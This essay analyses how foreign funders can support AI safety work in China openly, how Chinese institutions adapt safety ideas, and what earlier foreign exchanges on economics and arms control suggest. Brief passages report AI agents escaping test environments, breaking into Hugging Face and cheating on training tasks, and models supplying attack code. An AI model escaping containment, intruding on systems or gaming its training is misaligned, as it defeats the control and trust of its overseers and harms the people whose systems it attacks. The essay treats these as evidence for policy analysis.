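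These experiments made people read criticism whether they wanted to or not. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) first asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three articles they would like to read. About a third picked the one about American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19. He then randomly assigned each person to read either the criticism or an article about monster films. The criticism had almost no effect on people who had wanted to read it. Among those who had not, satisfaction with the central government rose by 3 points and with local government by 4.8 points. Despite this backlash, the same people became 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into China's early handling of the outbreak.

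A researcher in Hangzhou who downloads a British test for AI agents has chosen to read foreign work, so by analogy the British label should do little harm with her. But her dean and the officials above him may hear of the test only through a hostile newspaper story. Gruffydd-Jones found that Chinese state media report foreign human rights pressure mainly when it comes from the United States, especially when tensions are high. A foreign link that is harmless in a quiet month could therefore do a lot of harm in a month like September 2026.

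The results apply only loosely to AI. Survey answers changed by a modest 3 to 12 points, and the respondents were members of the public reacting to criticism of their country. Wagner feared a government crackdown, and ministries don't simply follow average public opinion.

### Which kinds of foreignness cost most

Foreign demands for restraint probably meet the most resistance. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports experiments in which American protectionism lowered Chinese citizens' support for trade and for technology cooperation. The reaction was partly a wish to retaliate against the United States in particular. Chip export restrictions are a similar measure, so a foreigner who asks China to slow down is likely to meet people who are already less willing to cooperate.

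Lao Mein made much the same point in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* by imagining a scientist with a friend in the Politburo. The scientist would have to explain that a few Americans wanted treaties limiting AI just as their country was trying to cripple China's AI, and then vouch for those Americans' good faith.

Foreign money seems to cause less offence when it is commercial. Kaeppel, Mo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in China and found that they viewed German investment positively. Germans rated Chinese investment far below investment from the European Union or the United States and overestimated its size thirtyfold, so suspicion of foreign money is not unique to China. But unlike a carmaker, whose reasons for investing abroad everyone understands, a foundation that pays for safety research has to explain what it wants.

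An experiment by Efrat and Yair looked directly at non-profits, though in Israel. Respondents saw foreign-funded groups as slightly more threatening than locally funded ones, but were no keener to restrict them. A group's political leaning had a much stronger effect. If Chinese readers are similar, they will care more about what a safety project is for than about who pays for it. But the Overseas NGO Law applies regardless of public opinion, so the police and cautious university administrators are more likely to penalise a project for taking foreign charitable money than the public is.

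Science is probably the least risky kind of foreign help to make visible. Speakers at the launch of Tsinghua's safety hub publicly named the Californian and British examples it was modelled on. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) offers weak support, since it tested how American adults respond to a Chinese source rather than the reverse. The researchers expected people to trust a language model less, and be less persuaded by it, if it was labelled Chinese rather than American, but the label did not affect how persuasive the model was.

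People may also accept foreign criticism more readily when they know the problem first-hand. In interviews in a Chinese city in 2016, most people accepted foreign criticism of China's air pollution, which they had seen themselves, even when it came from the United States. American criticism of the use of ivory in traditional medicine, which few had thought about before, drew the angriest replies. The interviews covered only 40 people on pollution and 30 on ivory, so they are weak evidence. Most Chinese citizens have presumably thought as little about losing control of AI as they had about ivory, but an engineer whose own agent has cheated on a training task has seen the problem and may be more open to foreign criticism.

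Bad news about America can also be useful evidence. *Call Me By Your Name* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2025) found in two experiments that news of American racial discrimination helped the Chinese government's propaganda, but also made Chinese respondents more supportive of minority rights and more critical of their own country's record. The American companies' reports about their escaped agents might have a similar double effect.

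It is harder to judge whether ties to foreign subcultures should be visible, because the evidence is one forum argument. Lao Mein wrote that AI safety "isn't even a weird concept here", but that effective altruism was one. Someone had suggested translating a Harry Potter fan novel by the American AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Lao Mein begged readers never to do it. One commenter replied that most Americans would find the novel embarrassing too. Another thought the novel worked in the West because technical people there often enjoy such fiction, and technical people in China might not.

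Whoever is right, a project can easily do without the subculture. Researchers can test whether a person can stop an AI agent without reading or mentioning a novel, and omitting it deceives no one. However, they might deceive people if they don't name the effective altruist foundation that paid for the test.

### Leading, staying quiet and hiding

"Low profile" can describe three quite different practices:

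- Chinese partners lead openly. They choose the work, sign it and speak for it, and the acknowledgements say what foreigners contributed.
- The foreign supporter stays quiet. It issues no press release and asks for no logo, but the partner, the participants and the authorities know about the support, and anyone else who asks gets a straight answer.
- Someone hides who pays or who directs the work, by leaving it out where readers would expect it or by giving a false account.

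Presenting Chinese partners as the leaders is honest as long as they do lead. If a foundation in California approves each year's topics, putting a Chinese professor's name on the cover deceives readers about who controls the agenda.

A foreign funder can reasonably go unnamed when its identity wouldn't change anyone's judgement of the work. If a foundation buys computers for a laboratory that publishes its code, a reader can check the results without knowing who paid for the computers. Leaving the funder unnamed is less defensible for policy advice, where the name belongs on the first page. A reader who has no reason to suspect foreign money won't think to ask about it, so disclosing the funder only on request is close to hiding it.

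Much of the worry about visibility also comes from confusing different audiences. The police know about a lawful foreign grant before the work starts, so the government could only discover it later, as Wagner imagines, if the funder had skipped the paperwork. The foundation and its partner still have to decide what to tell colleagues and readers, but they don't have to publicize the grant to the general public.

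### The case for hiding

The case for hiding foreign help is better than it may sound. An argument about losing control of AI is no worse because an American paid for it, but the experiments suggest that some people would reject it for that reason. Scientific journals sometimes hide authors' names from reviewers to prevent this kind of bias. If the danger is as great as many researchers think, a funder might feel that a small omission is justified to get a Chinese official to consider the evidence calmly. Hiding the help could also spare a young researcher unfair attacks online.

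The comparison with journals fails because reviewers know that the editor has removed the names and have agreed to this, while the official in Beijing has not agreed to it and thinks she is reading independent Chinese advice. She also has good reason to want the funder's name, because funders sometimes influence the conclusions of research they pay for. Similarly, if a Chinese foundation secretly paid a Washington think tank to argue that American companies should slow down, few Americans would accept that the source was irrelevant.

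Protecting a young researcher is a good reason for discretion. A funder can leave her photograph out of its fundraising material and let her decide whether to give interviews. It can do both without misleading her employer or her readers.

### The case against hiding

The main objection to hiding foreign support is that it deceives the people whose judgement the funder claims to want. Advocates of domestic ownership hope that Chinese scientists and officials will weigh the evidence and reach their own conclusions. A funder who controls what they know about the source of that evidence is managing them instead. Concealment would also be odd in AI safety, where much of the research is about whether AI systems deceive the people who oversee them.

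The Chinese side bears most of the legal risk. Article 32 of the Overseas NGO Law, as ChinaFile quotes it, forbids Chinese recipients to accept even "covert agency" from a foreign non-profit that hasn't completed the paperwork. The Ministry of Public Security had issued no formal written guidance on foreign non-profits' donations to domestic ones, so a Chinese partner can't be sure how the police would interpret a doubtful arrangement. The professor who signed for the money, perhaps without knowing that anything was hidden, could face the consequences after the foreign programme officer who designed the arrangement has gone home.

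Exposure of a hidden foreign grant would also confirm the sceptics' suspicions. An official who calls an openly declared grant an influence operation may be mistaken, and the university can show him the terms. But if the university has concealed the funder, his description is fairly accurate, and he has reason to look again at every other researcher with foreign friends, including those who never took foreign money.

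Chinese non-profits have little public trust to lose. ChinaTalk describes corruption scandals that badly damaged confidence in large charities, and Nick Corvino heard scepticism about donating when he spoke to people off the record for the article. *The impact of non-profit regulatory instruments on civic engagement intention in China* says transparency in the Chinese sector is low, and points out that without disclosure people can't tell whether a non-profit is behaving properly. A safety group that publishes its donors' names would therefore give people information that other non-profits often don't.

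#### How the risk of exposure grows

Suppose a hidden arrangement has an independent 10% chance of being exposed each year. The chance of exposure is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over five years and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, over ten.

The 10% yearly chance is only an illustration, and the ten-year risk depends heavily on it. At 2% a year it would be 18%, and at 20% it would be 89%. The yearly chance probably also rises as more people learn the secret, and jumps if an employee leaves angry or the police open an unrelated inquiry.

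A funder who hides its role avoids the certain damage of an open foreign label but risks greater damage if it is exposed. With a 65% risk of exposure, hiding is better only if exposure would do less than about one and a half times as much damage as openness (1 ÷ 0.65). Over five years the risk is lower, and the limit rises to about two and a half times. Exposure would reveal the deception as well as the foreign funding, and might lead the police to investigate the partner, so I expect it to do far more damage than that.

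The sum leaves out whatever good the project does before anyone finds out about the foreign help. Even five useful years might not justify the risk, because exposure would make every result from them start to look like something a foreigner had bought. An official who had cited one in a meeting would have good reason not to cite another.

Secret funding becomes riskier as the number of projects grows. If a foundation secretly supports five Chinese groups, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure per year, the chance that at least one is exposed within a year is 41%. The others would then fall under suspicion too.

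### A newspaper test

A simple way to check an arrangement is to imagine a Chinese newspaper reporting all of it, including who paid and how much, who chose the subject, who could change the conclusions, what the funder hoped to gain and what each Chinese participant knew. The arrangement passes if the Chinese partner could defend it under her own name and no participant, official or reader would learn from the article that somebody had misled them.

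An arrangement can pass the test even if the article about it would be unfriendly. A newspaper that called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook could write something unpleasant about almost any American grant, so requiring praise would rule out nearly everything. It would also let through some bad projects, since a newspaper might praise a foreign engineer who helped improve censorship. The test only checks whether an arrangement is honest, so someone still has to ask whether the work is worth doing.

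| Arrangement | An account that would probably pass | An account that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Translation grant | A Chinese university chose a textbook on testing AI, a foreign foundation paid for the translation, and the title page says so | The foundation chose only essays urging China to slow down, and readers thought a Chinese editor had selected them |
| Joint benchmark | A Chinese and a foreign university designed the tests together, named their funders and published the code | The foreign team gave its own government unpublished weaknesses in Chinese models without telling its partner |
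| Fellowship abroad | A foundation paid a researcher for a year in London on published terms, with no duties afterwards | The foundation expected fellows to report on their Chinese employers or to promote its policies |
| Funded policy paper | A professor chose the question and the recommendations, and every copy names the foreign funder | The funder approved the recommendations, and the officials who read them didn't know it existed |

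Translation grants raise few problems when the Chinese side picks the text. The text is openly foreign, so acknowledging foreign money tells readers little more. A funder could still mislead people through the selection. Twelve essays on one side of an argument give a false picture of foreign opinion even if every sentence is accurate, and including a good critic would help.

Joint benchmarks, which are shared sets of tests for AI models, should work best, because authors normally list their employers and funders and anyone can rerun the tests. Unpublished results are harder to handle. Both teams need to agree beforehand who will be told first if the tests show, for example, that a Chinese model can hack into power stations. Without that agreement, an honest scientist could be vilified in the press.

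A fellowship abroad involves less paperwork, but the foreign label attaches to one person and stays on her CV. Before she applies, she should know where the money comes from and have a chance to consult her university. Some good candidates will decline, and funders should respect that decision.

The policy paper is the hardest case, even when everyone tells the truth. Suppose the professor sincerely believes that China should delay the release of its strongest open models. A newspaper could still accurately report that an American foundation paid for advice to hold back a Chinese industry. The money would be foreign and the call for restraint would look foreign too, so the paper may not be useful even if it discloses its funding. The foundation would do better to fund an experiment on what people can do with those models, publish the data, and let the professor write her advice on her university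 salary.

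## What changes when the ideas are adapted

A professor who writes her own advice may reach a conclusion that no foreign funder would have chosen. Chinese institutions have changed most of the AI safety ideas they adopted, and foreigners who compare the adapted versions with the originals disagree about whether these are sensible adjustments or weak copies. Two lines of research from outside AI help tell them apart.

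In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the international relations scholar Amitav Acharya studied how Southeast Asian governments responded to foreign norms. He used the term localization for the way local actors rework a foreign idea to fit their existing beliefs and institutions. They describe it in familiar terms, attach it to something people already accept, and cut the parts that clash. In the 1990s, Southeast Asian governments took up the European-rooted idea of cooperative security and built a regional forum around it, but kept their habits of informal talks and decision by consensus. They rejected a proposal to relax their rule against interfering in each other's affairs.

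On Acharya's account, changing a foreign idea is a normal way of accepting it. But he was explaining which ideas spread, and an idea can spread without doing any good.

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why reforms fail in developing countries, describe isomorphic mimicry, in which an institution copies the outward form of a successful one without its function. An anti-corruption agency might have an excellent statute and an impressive headquarters but never prosecute anyone powerful. Mimicry works because donors can easily see the form and rarely check the function.

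Together, these ideas give a fairly simple test. An adaptation passes if local actors reworked the idea and their version still does its job. A rule about dangerous AI does its job if it changes what a developer does when a model turns out to be dangerous. A Chinese rule could pass even if it looks nothing like its foreign counterpart. The foreign rule could itself fail, and so could a faithful translation of it.

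### The 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab introduced his 45-degree principle in a speech at the 2024 World AI Conference. Under the principle, developers should make a model's safety rise by at least as much as its capability. On a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, equal gains in both follow a 45-degree line.

The principle suits a country whose leaders want both development and safety, because it doesn't require choosing between them. But it still sets a demanding standard. Cognitive Revolution reports that Chinese models are visibly below that standard today, and that people in the Chinese field don't much dispute this. The principle is therefore probably more than a slogan meant to flatter Chinese companies.

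The principle has no stopping point. Under a threshold rule, a developer that finds its model can help a novice make a pathogen must hold the model back until specified protections are in place. The 45-degree line allows any capability, however dangerous, as long as safety keeps up. Neither capability nor safety has a natural unit, so whether they have risen "equally" depends on who designs the scores.

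Suppose an old model scores 40 on both scales and its successor scores 90 on both, so both models are exactly on the line. If the safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, the old model answers 60% of them and the new one answers 10%. If the new model's answers are ten times as harmful, the expected harm still rises by two-thirds (10 × 0.1 = 1, compared with 1 × 0.6 = 0.6).

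Shanghai AI Lab has since filled much of this gap on paper. The risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI adds "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) still cites the 45-degree principle as its guide and calls it a framework for "balancing AI safety and capability". The laboratory's AI45Lab web page for version 1.5 lists self-replication, dishonesty under pressure and AI research outside intended control among the risks to test.

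The laboratory attached a foreign stopping rule to a Chinese principle, which is close to localization as Acharya describes it. It is harder to tell whether the rule kept its function. No model crossed a red line in the laboratory's published tests, so the rule hasn't yet prevented a launch.

### Rules for services and open models

Chinese regulation applies mostly to the services companies offer the public, and much less to the underlying models. Part of the reasoning is practical, as Cognitive Revolution explains. The strongest models have around a trillion parameters, so a person in a mental health crisis will be using one through an app rather than running it on a laptop, and the company behind the app can add a monitor that cuts off a dangerous conversation. American safety researchers more often ask what a model could do in the worst case, whoever is using it.

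The 2026 rules on AI companions show a strength of the Chinese approach, which addresses harms that Western frameworks for catastrophic risk mostly leave out. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes how five agencies banned virtual partners for minors and required parental consent for users under 14. Companies must also intervene when a user seems to be at high risk, such as from suicidal thoughts, and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The agencies dropped a stricter draft requirement for a human to take over such conversations, which would have been hard to meet at scale.

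The approach works much less well for open models, because anyone who downloads a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, can run it without the company's filters or monitors. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The next day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* concludes that officials did not consider the open release of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM 5.2 an unacceptable risk. Such models are too large to run on laptops, but a well-funded criminal group can rent the computers it needs.

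Openly released models can help people investigate attacks, a safety benefit that Western advocates of closed models can overlook. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. A rule that kept every strong model closed would have made the analysis harder.

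Chinese rules are also starting to cover more than services. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions required universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees review AI projects before they begin. Certain high-risk projects also need an expert review. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that a standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing may sort open models into tiers. In late October the newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered new Chinese export controls on AI and said they did not mean the end of open weights.

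Xi's July speech gives regulators some grounds for going further. He distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, and DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* reads this as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models' design. A service regulator can catch a secondary risk, such as an app that harms children, but an inherent risk is present in every copy of the model's weights. If the new release rules require companies to test for severe misuse before publishing weights, they will close the largest gap in the Chinese approach.

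### CAICT's medium-to-low priority

In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a 58-page report that sets priorities for dealing with AI risks. It considers how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. Concordia AI describes four levels:

| Priority | CAICT's reasons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious, likely and already present in current systems | None given |
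| Medium | Fairly low severity, but likely, with mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries |
| Medium-to-low | Very high severity, but unlikely soon, with immature technology | Self-aware AI and loss of control linked to AGI |
| Low | Limited reach, or technology still at an early stage | New uses of AI that nobody has widely deployed |

CAICT therefore ranks a chatbot that leaks data above the loss of control over AI. The method is defensible and will be familiar to any ministry that has to divide a budget, but it seems to let low likelihood outweigh almost any severity. Suppose each data leak does 1 unit of harm and there are 100 leaks a year, while loss of control would do a million units of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected yearly harm is 100 units from leaks and 1,000 from loss of control. These numbers are invented, and a much lower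 chance of losing control would reverse the order, but CAICT's categories don't show how low it would have to be.

Near-term likelihood is also a poor guide when the safeguards take years to develop. CAICT partly answers this objection by calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, at first thought later rounds covered little more than hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but he corrected himself after finding detailed tests of coding models.

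In those tests, CAICT examined 15 open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. When non-experts asked in plain language, the models gave them working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. But CAICT doesn't name the models in most of its results, so a company choosing a model can't tell which two were rated high risk. The tests also concern misuse and faulty code, so Ding's correction doesn't show that CAICT kept testing for power-seeking.

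The ranking was easier to defend in November 2025 than it is now. Since then, agents from American companies have got out of their test environments, and TC260 has written that AI already shows an accelerating tendency to improve itself. By CAICT's own criteria, likelihood and maturity have both gone up. If CAICT ranks loss of control higher in its next report, that will be good evidence that it updates the ranking as the facts change. If the ranking stays the same, "medium-to-low" will look more like a polite way to set the subject aside.

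Treating the risk as distant can also encourage people to hurry. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the dangers that American companies describe, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), which quotes him, also mentions a DeepSeek paper in which the company's founder and others warn that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", so at least one leading Chinese developer evidently sees some of the risks already.

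### What the companies have published

The Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments after Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did. According to Cognitive Revolution, the promised Chinese frameworks had still not appeared by mid-2026, and no public report up to December describes one appearing since. The practice has spread elsewhere. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published a policy, none of them Chinese.

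Safety evaluations are somewhat more common. According to Cognitive Revolution, five of ten Chinese companies publish them. SemiAnalysis's count by model is much bleaker, but the two are compatible because a company needs to publish only once to be among the five. About half the companies seem to publish evaluations, but only occasionally.

Some Chinese developers have nevertheless acted cautiously. *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 by Z.ai in September 2026 and, in October, curbs on using Kimi for cyberattacks. A staged release lets a developer see what early users do with a model before everyone has access. Z.ai seems to have done part of what a framework is for without publishing one, which is the reverse of mimicry. Outsiders still can't tell what would make the company take the same care next time.

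The Western record is a poor standard for comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. None of the nine companies it graded scored above C- for managing existential risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, so its graders may be strict. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, but neither did xAI or the French developer Mistral.

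Even frameworks that haven't been weakened can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them. The median score was about 18%, and a company combining the best practices of all its peers would get 54%. Commitments were often too loose for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them, which is close to what Andrews and his colleagues mean by mimicry. Foreign campaigners would gain little by persuading Z.ai to publish a framework of that quality.

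They would still have gained a way to tell whether a company had retreated from its commitments. The Future of Life Institute could show that American companies had retreated only because those companies had written down what they would do. Nobody could show the same of Z.ai, because it never set a threshold.

### Concordia's risk measurements

Tests of the models are a better guide than company documents. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers both Chinese and foreign models. Its first report, which Concordia summarised in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, looked at models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. It covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. By July 2026 the platform plotted 47 models and had added manipulation to the risks it covered.

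Concordia builds its scores from existing benchmarks. Some measure capability, such as whether a model can exploit a software flaw or find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Others measure safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers truthfully. Each model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and a Risk Index combines the two. A model that becomes more capable without becoming safer is therefore rated a higher risk, much as Zhou's principle implies.

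In the 2025 report, the highest Risk Index reached by any model so far had risen over the year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. A running record cannot fall, so the size of each rise matters more than its direction. Safeguards were often weak. Only 15% of the models refused to answer more than 80% of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

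The risk from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed low throughout, while the risk from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's rose early and then fell in the three areas of misuse. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, published in May, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving across the field, but safety on loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that companies know how to train a model to refuse, and customers and regulators can easily see when it doesn't, but few customers ask whether a model would mislead the people overseeing it.

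The loss-of-control result depends on indirect signs, such as an honesty test on which only four models scored above 80 in 2025 and 30% scored below 50. Honesty is worth measuring because a dishonest model might hide its abilities or intentions, but a flat score doesn't mean that anyone is about to lose control of a model. The misuse scores probably make open models look safer than they are, because a user who has the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing.

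Concordia's August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is consistent with the better safeguards found in May, since capability may have grown faster than protection. But Concordia had launched a new version of the platform three weeks earlier. Part of the jump may come from changes in method, so it would be unwise to compare the August figure with the 2025 percentages.

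Cognitive Revolution argues that the American lead in average safety would mostly disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic. It notes that Adam Gleave of FAR.AI found a similar order among the models when he tested how easily people could jailbreak them. Loss-of-control safety stagnated in a sample that included American models, so Chinese adaptation can't fully explain the stagnation.

### Dilution or correction

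People who think adaptation has diluted AI safety can point to what Chinese institutions left out. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to gain little support, and thinks joint work against cyber, biological and chemical threats from criminals has better prospects.

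Official texts can have the same weakness. AI Safety in China reported that the revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, and that new guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. Those risks include the worst emergencies, so the guidelines may be mimicry.

The opposite view is that Chinese institutions have corrected some Western mistakes. Western frameworks depend heavily on each company's willingness to restrain itself, and four leading companies became less willing as competition grew. A government standard applies to all competitors, so no company falls behind by obeying it. CNA describes China's emerging system as a mix of developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. If the state enforces this system, it is more reliable than a company's voluntary promise.

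For now, the system lacks thresholds. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies AI governance, says that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. She says the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. If companies leave thresholds to the state, as Labenz suspects, and the state relies on companies' good conduct for testing, each can reasonably assume that the other is handling safety.

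The view that adaptation dilutes AI safety ideas is stronger on loss of control, and the view that it corrects them is stronger on misuse and everyday harm. In both cases Chinese actors adapted the ideas themselves, so outsiders who object to the result are disagreeing with them, not fixing a copying error. Their objections are useful when they show, with a test or a worked example, what the Chinese version misses, rather than complain that it differs from the original.

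TC260 offers the best opportunity. Its 90-page report on AI agents identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. The report concentrates on data leaks and misused tools, but it also discusses limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia has joined TC260's working group on AI safety, so it can now ask the committee to require a test for the stagnation it measured.

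## Earlier foreign ideas that China took up or rejected

Chinese institutions were adapting foreign ideas long before AI safety, and enough time has passed to see which of those ideas lasted. The four cases here are market economics, nuclear arms control, environmental policy, and the village elections and legal aid that foreign groups supported from the 1990s. The same questions apply to each: who invited whom, who paid, who argued for the idea inside China, what it became, and what happened when the political climate changed.

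### Market economics on a river boat

By the mid-1980s Chinese reformers wanted to leave the planned economy but feared what unregulated markets might do. In 1985 they spent about a week on the *Bashan*, a cruise ship on the Yangtze, with foreign economists who included János Kornai of Hungary, Włodzimierz Brus of Poland and the American Nobel laureate James Tobin. Chinese state bodies organised the meeting with the World Bank, the main foreign sponsor. China had taken its seat at the bank in 1980 and was itself a shareholder.

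Kornai's talk seems to have mattered most. He described a "market economy with macroeconomic management", in which firms respond to markets while the state steers the economy as a whole. Batson (2017), in *The lasting influence of “Kornai fever” in China*, explains that this suited reformers who had given up on planning but disliked the idea of random market forces. Caixin Global's *How the Compass Used to Steer China’s Reforms First Took Form* (2018) credits three economists, Wu Jinglian, Ma Hong and Edwin Lim, with coining the standard Chinese term for this management, *hongguan tiaokong* (宏观调控), on the ship's deck. Lim worked for the World Bank, so a representative of a foreign institution helped name a central idea in Chinese economic policy.

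The foreigners disagreed about how fast to move and by what route, so the Chinese had to choose, and they didn't always choose well. For example, in the summer of 1988 the leadership announced that it would free most prices, then dropped the plan after shoppers rushed to buy before prices rose. LSE's *Book Review* (2017) of *Unlikely Partners*, Julian Gewirtz's history of these exchanges, stresses that China kept to socialism throughout.

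Zhao Ziyang, premier at the time of the conference, protected the reformers politically. He was put under house arrest after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and official histories left him out, according to the Star Tribune's review of *Unlikely Partners*. Even so, the party made a "socialist market economy" its official goal in 1992.

Gewirtz argues that without Western economists China would not have reformed "as quickly, innovatively, and successfully" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *Julian Gewirtz on Unlikely Partners*). That claim can't be tested, and the reformers were already looking for a way out of central planning when they boarded the *Bashan* for the 1985 conference. But the foreign contribution was clearly larger than the official account suggests. NCUSCR (2017), an American group that promotes ties with China, says the Chinese government is still reluctant to acknowledge it fully. The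 hosts had no need to conceal the economists at the time, and the state played down their role only later. Public thanks would therefore be a poor measure of the conference's success.

### Nuclear arms control

China was at first much less receptive to arms control. In a 1963 report for Premier Zhou Enlai, Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's bomb project, called a new treaty banning most nuclear tests "a big scam". The Americans and Soviets had already done most of the tests they needed, while China had not yet done any.

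The American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky began to change this in 1988. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) reconstructs the events from Panofsky's diary and Chinese memoirs. Panofsky already advised the Chinese government on building a particle collider, so he had a reason to be in Beijing and a good reputation there. On 23 May he met about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts, many of them from the weapons programme. The only other American was an undergraduate who took notes. After Panofsky introduced the American committee he chaired, the first question was where its budget came from. He said it came from private foundations and the committee's accumulated funds.

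Zhu stayed away. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate who had gone to the United States with Zhu as a student in 1946, arranged a lunch for Zhu and Panofsky. Lee also wrote to a marshal with influence over nuclear policy to vouch for Panofsky. Zhu asked the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, for permission, and formal talks began that October. The Chinese participants reported to him every night, and he suggested what to ask and say the next day. He later declined to seek foreign foundation money for Chinese research on arms control. So the idea and the invitation came from abroad, but Chinese officials controlled and paid for their own side.

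Zhu had practical reasons to take part, because he and his colleagues expected Washington to push for a ban on all nuclear tests and wanted to know what was coming. In 1986 they had already persuaded the government to speed up its testing, and they did so again in 1992, when the American proposal arrived. On 29 July 1996, hours after the last explosion of that series, China announced that it would stop testing. The dialogue may therefore have helped China's weapons designers plan around a treaty as well as helping China join it.

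#### The experts it produced

Zhu also made arms control physics a recognised branch of applied physics in China and started training students in it. His assistant, Zou Yunhua, attended the 1988 meetings and later worked with Panofsky in California. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, a 2000 study by Gill and Medeiros, cites a January 1994 article in which she called a comprehensive test ban "an inevitable development". She then served in the delegation that negotiated the treaty. Her career is about the clearest published example of a path from a foreign dialogue into Chinese policy.

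These experts didn't become lobbyists for foreign interests. Sun Xiangli, a physicist at a Chinese weapons institute, held visiting posts at Stanford University. Her 1997 paper for a Stanford centre set out both the military's worry that China was "not technically ready" to sign the nuclear test ban treaty and the foreign ministry's reasons for signing anyway.

The military and the weapons laboratories wanted more tests, while the ministry argued that refusing would damage China's image as a responsible power. Foreign pressure strengthened the ministry's case. Japan froze aid grants over the tests, and three Central Asian neighbours protested against pollution from the test site. The leaders sided with the ministry, but Gill and Medeiros found that the reasons given publicly concerned China's national interests, not shared security.

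In 1996 the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguished adaptation, in which a government changes its behaviour to pursue the same goals, from learning, in which its goals or basic beliefs change. He thought adaptation explained most of the change in China's arms control policy, and the rush to test before the ban supports him. The best evidence of learning is a 1991 speech in California in which Zhu said people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. But this was close to China's official position, so it doesn't show that his American colleagues changed his mind.

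The participants themselves disagree about what changed minds in China. Panofsky believed that the talks helped to persuade China to give up "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers had hoped to use for large construction projects. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had argued with Panofsky about these explosions, said that he changed his own mind because of the pollution. Wang can't settle the question, because advocates tend to credit themselves, people who change their minds seldom credit their opponents, and most of the Chinese archives are closed.

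The talks have not persuaded China to limit the size of its arsenal. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes Frank Klotz, a nuclear policy official under President Obama, who said that China did not appear "the least bit interested" in formal discussions about it.

#### The laboratories and the Cox Report

Cooperation between U.S. and Chinese weapons laboratories went beyond talk and ended sooner. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes it in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Chinese scientists courted the Americans for years. In 1990 they showed their nuclear test site to five visitors, but only two were full weapons scientists, and the other three were associated with American intelligence analysis.

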